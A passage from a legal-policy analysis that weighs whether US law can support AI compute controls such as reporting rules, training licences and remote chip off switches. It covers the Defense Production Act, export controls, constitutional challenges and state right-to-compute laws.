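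The Act may also lapse. President Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends the Act only from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Section 705 is worded to last two years longer than the Act, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list it as exempt from expiry. After a lapse, a developer could argue that the power had ended, or that there was no longer an Act to administer. Anyone judging a control based on the Act should check whether Congress has renewed the Act.

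### Could the Act support a cap?

Title I of the Act gives the president much stronger powers. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the president can put government orders first, make companies accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities. A president might try to use the allocation power to decide who gets AI chips, which would work like a cap on compute.

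Nobody knows whether a court would allow this, because presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A shortage of chips for the armed forces might meet this test, but a wish to slow down AI probably would not, because the government would be limiting chips to keep anyone from using them rather than to supply the military.

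CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* treats the Act as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI, but suggests that the allocation power might be best reserved for emergencies. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would require this by limiting Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. That limit would not apply to the power to require reports. The bill would also extend the Act to 2031, and a House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026.

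### Where export-control law stops

The Export Control Reform Act clearly lets BIS require licenses for shipments of chips to foreign buyers. Its authority over rented computing is less certain, because the chip stays where it is. A cloud company could argue that Congress gave BIS power over goods and technology, not over services. BIS treats a change in who uses a chip as a new transfer, but WilmerHale's doubts about its authority are reasonable. The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle the question.

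Export law can also affect a developer inside the United States, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if both are in California. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, note that the order behind the Fable 5 suspension, which told Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, was the first American export control on an AI model. They also report that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. Such an order would normally affect a smaller share, since export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, but it could still stop a good deal of work.

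None of this gives BIS the power to license a training run that involves only Americans and American hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed licensing. A compulsory licence to train would need a new statute.

### How judges read unclear laws

Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, even if they would have read the law differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still respect discretion that Congress has clearly given to officials. The words "in his discretion" in section 705 therefore help a president who wants reports, but BIS can no longer rely on judges to accept its reading of an ambiguous phrase.

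The major questions doctrine makes broad controls even harder. When officials claim a power of vast economic and political importance, they must show that Congress clearly authorized it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a vague part of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country's electricity generation away from coal. Rozenshtein adds that the Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

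A national cap on compute would be a natural target for the major questions doctrine because it could cost many billions of dollars and no existing law clearly mentions one. The government would answer that the Defense Production Act exists to let presidents direct the economy, and Rozenshtein accepts that Congress clearly authorised some compulsion. But he thinks the government's case weakens the further an order goes beyond buying existing products ahead of other customers. A survey that takes 15 companies 5,000 hours a year is hard to describe as a major question.

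Mark and Scher (2025) reach the same conclusion about licensing in *Governing AI R&D*, although they support restrictions on dangerous AI and work for organisations concerned with its risks. They think Congress would have to pass a new law, and they worry that ordinary rule-making would be too slow for AI. A statute could address both problems by letting an agency change a compute threshold within stated limits. After *Loper Bright*, Congress should write that permission into the law, because an agency can't rely on a court to infer it.

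### Is a model protected speech?

Developers can make two arguments that the First Amendment, which restricts laws that limit speech, covers their work. Software can express ideas to other programmers, and training a model to answer in a certain way involves choices like a newspaper editor's.

The best-known case on software is *Bernstein v. Department of State*. A mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. A district court held in 1996 that his source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, so that opinion is not binding precedent. Developers can cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) for the argument about editors. In that case, the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions about what to show on social media are protected expression, though several justices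 doubted how far that principle extends to algorithms.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. A researcher can learn from an algorithm, but people don't read billions of weights to learn a developer's views. Courts also allow some limits on what code does, even when the code is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted the program's function. A limit on training operations applies regardless of what the model will output, so the government could defend it in the same way.

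A critic's best reply is *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax on ink and paper that singled out the press and fell mainly on a few large newspapers. If models are speech, chips are something like ink, and a compute threshold also affects only a few large companies. The comparison is imperfect because newspapers used nearly all the taxed ink for publishing, while developers use chips for many things besides expression. The government would also say that it chose the largest training runs because of their danger.

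Writing for the Cato Institute, Inserra (2024) argues more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* that licensing would protect established AI companies and leave users with a narrower range of viewpoints. This works better as a policy objection than a constitutional one, because many lawful rules keep some competitors out. His objection to rules that target particular viewpoints is a much stronger constitutional argument. A licensing office that considered a model's politics would probably lose in court, even if its compute threshold was neutral.

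If a court treated releasing a model as speech, a licence would be a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and judges are very suspicious of these. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court ruled that a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a judge. Mark and Scher expect a release licence with such procedures to survive a court challenge. They think a ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

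### When is a report compelled speech?

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. But in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make lawyers include plain facts about costs in their advertisements. A developer's chip count or FLOP total is also a plain fact, and the developer would report it to an agency in confidence, without having to repeat a government message in public. Companies file tax returns and safety data on similar terms.

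A developer could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) in reply. An appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought this forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A question such as "Is your model aligned with human values?" would raise the same problem. An AI reporting law is therefore safer if it requires companies to report measurements, test results and incidents, and leaves out questions that can be answered only with an opinion.

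### When do inspectors need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant when an owner refused to let them in. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get because the inspector doesn't need evidence of a violation, and a neutral plan for choosing sites can be enough.

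The government might claim the warrant exception for closely regulated industries, which the Supreme Court applied to vehicle junkyards in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Data-centre owners already face export rules, and Congress could add more. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four such industries and refused to add hotels, although hotels need licences and follow many rules. It also held that hotel owners must have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before they hand over guest records. Officials should therefore expect to need a warrant to enter a data centre if the owner objects. Section 705 already lets the government ask a court to enforce a subpoena, so demanding records is legally safer than making an unannounced visit.

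Checks built into chips raise similar questions. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) recommends that such checks collect only limited information, such as snapshots of the model's weights or whether a run has passed a threshold. A yes-or-no answer about a threshold would reveal little, but snapshots of the weights are copies of the most valuable thing a developer owns.

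### When does a restriction take property?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. If the government seized a company's chips, the company would have a strong claim under *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that requiring farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop was a taking. Restrictions on use are harder to challenge. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), judges consider how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and what kind of action the government took.

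Owners of idle chips would argue that a GPU loses value quickly and has few uses besides computing. The government could cite *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). During the Second World War, officials ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could be used elsewhere, and the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation because the government had not taken possession of the mines. A peacetime halt would be harder to justify, especially if it lasted for months. If the owners won, the usual remedy would be money, which could mean about $400 million in the earlier estimate for a 100,000-chip site idle for 30 days.

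Reports to the government can also involve property, because they may contain trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals secrets it promised to keep. A confidentiality clause would therefore give developers grounds to seek compensation if the government broke it.

### A report, a licence and an off switch

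The table applies these tests to three controls.

| Legal question | Report | Licence to train | Remote off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a statute for it? | Arguably, while the Defense Production Act is in force | No clear one for domestic runs | No clear one for domestic chips |
| Does it restrict speech? | Barely, if it asks only for facts | Possibly, and seriously if officials judge a model's views | Possibly, if officials use it to silence a model |
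| Does it involve a search? | Little, if a judge can review demands for records | Yes, if inspectors check compliance on site | Little, unless the switch also collects data |
| Does it take property? | Only if officials leak trade secrets | Probably not, though a long refusal could be costly | Possibly, if chips stay idle for a long time |

A reporting requirement is clearly the control most likely to survive a court challenge. It is closest to a power that Congress has already granted, and it leaves the developer free to train, publish and use its chips. A new reporting statute would remove most of the remaining legal doubt.

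A licence requirement for training AI models could survive a court challenge if Congress authorised it and officials applied measurable safety standards. The government would have a better case for licensing a training run than for licensing a model's release, because training is one step removed from publishing. Vague standards would weaken that case, since a developer could claim that officials had used them to punish its opinions.

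An off switch could also violate the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which normally requires a hearing before the government deprives someone of property. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed officials to stop dangerous mining immediately because the law gave owners a prompt hearing afterwards. A halt during a cyberattack could meet that standard, but an open-ended halt based on officials' general unease about a developer probably could not.

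A rule requiring chipmakers to build the switch into future chips would be easier to defend than an order to rewrite the software of chips that customers already own, because Congress often requires safety features in new products. The dispute over whether the FBI could make Apple unlock an iPhone is little help here. Bernabei and colleagues recount that the FBI found another way into the San Bernardino attacker's phone before the court could decide. In a similar case in New York, a magistrate judge refused the government's request, but Rozenshtein points out that the government relied on a much weaker statute than the Defense Production Act.

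### Right-to-compute laws

Some states have tried to directly protect computing from regulation. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. According to the Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute in Michigan, new AI rules in Montana must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest in public health or safety. This standard resembles strict scrutiny, the test that courts apply to the most suspect restrictions on speech. The law puts the burden of proof on the state, as Thierer recommends.

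Montana's law also sets safety duties for AI that controls critical infrastructure. According to the Mackinac Center, companies must have a way to shut the AI down and return control to people within a reasonable time, and must review their risk management every year. Montana thus accepts an off switch that the company, rather than the government, operates.

Three other states took up similar bills for 2026, and none had passed when the Mackinac Center described them early that year. Ohio's bill had received four committee hearings, with nearly all the speakers in favour. New Hampshire's HB 1124 had received one hearing, and South Carolina's bill, apparently modelled on Montana's, was in committee. Early support is a poor guide to whether a bill passes, so it is worth checking a bill's final status before relying on it.

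A right-to-compute law can help challenge a state or local rule. If a Montana agency capped the number of chips a company could own, the company could ask a judge to make the agency prove that the cap was necessary and that nothing narrower would work. The state could more easily defend a reporting requirement, because the company could keep using its chips. But a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute or pass a specific exception to it. Some New Hampshire legislators wanted to put the right in the state constitution, where it would be much harder to remove.

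A state statute or constitution cannot block a valid federal control, because Article VI of the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld the federal ban on cannabis even for patients whom California allowed to grow their own. Chips cross state and national borders before anyone uses them, so Congress's power to regulate commerce is easier to establish for a data centre than for home-grown cannabis.

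Montana could still refuse to help enforce federal chip controls. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers, and the same principle would let a state refuse to provide inspectors for a federal chip register. A Montana company could also argue that Congress had not authorized a federal rule or that the rule violated the US Constitution, but a company in a state without a right-to-compute law could make the same argument.
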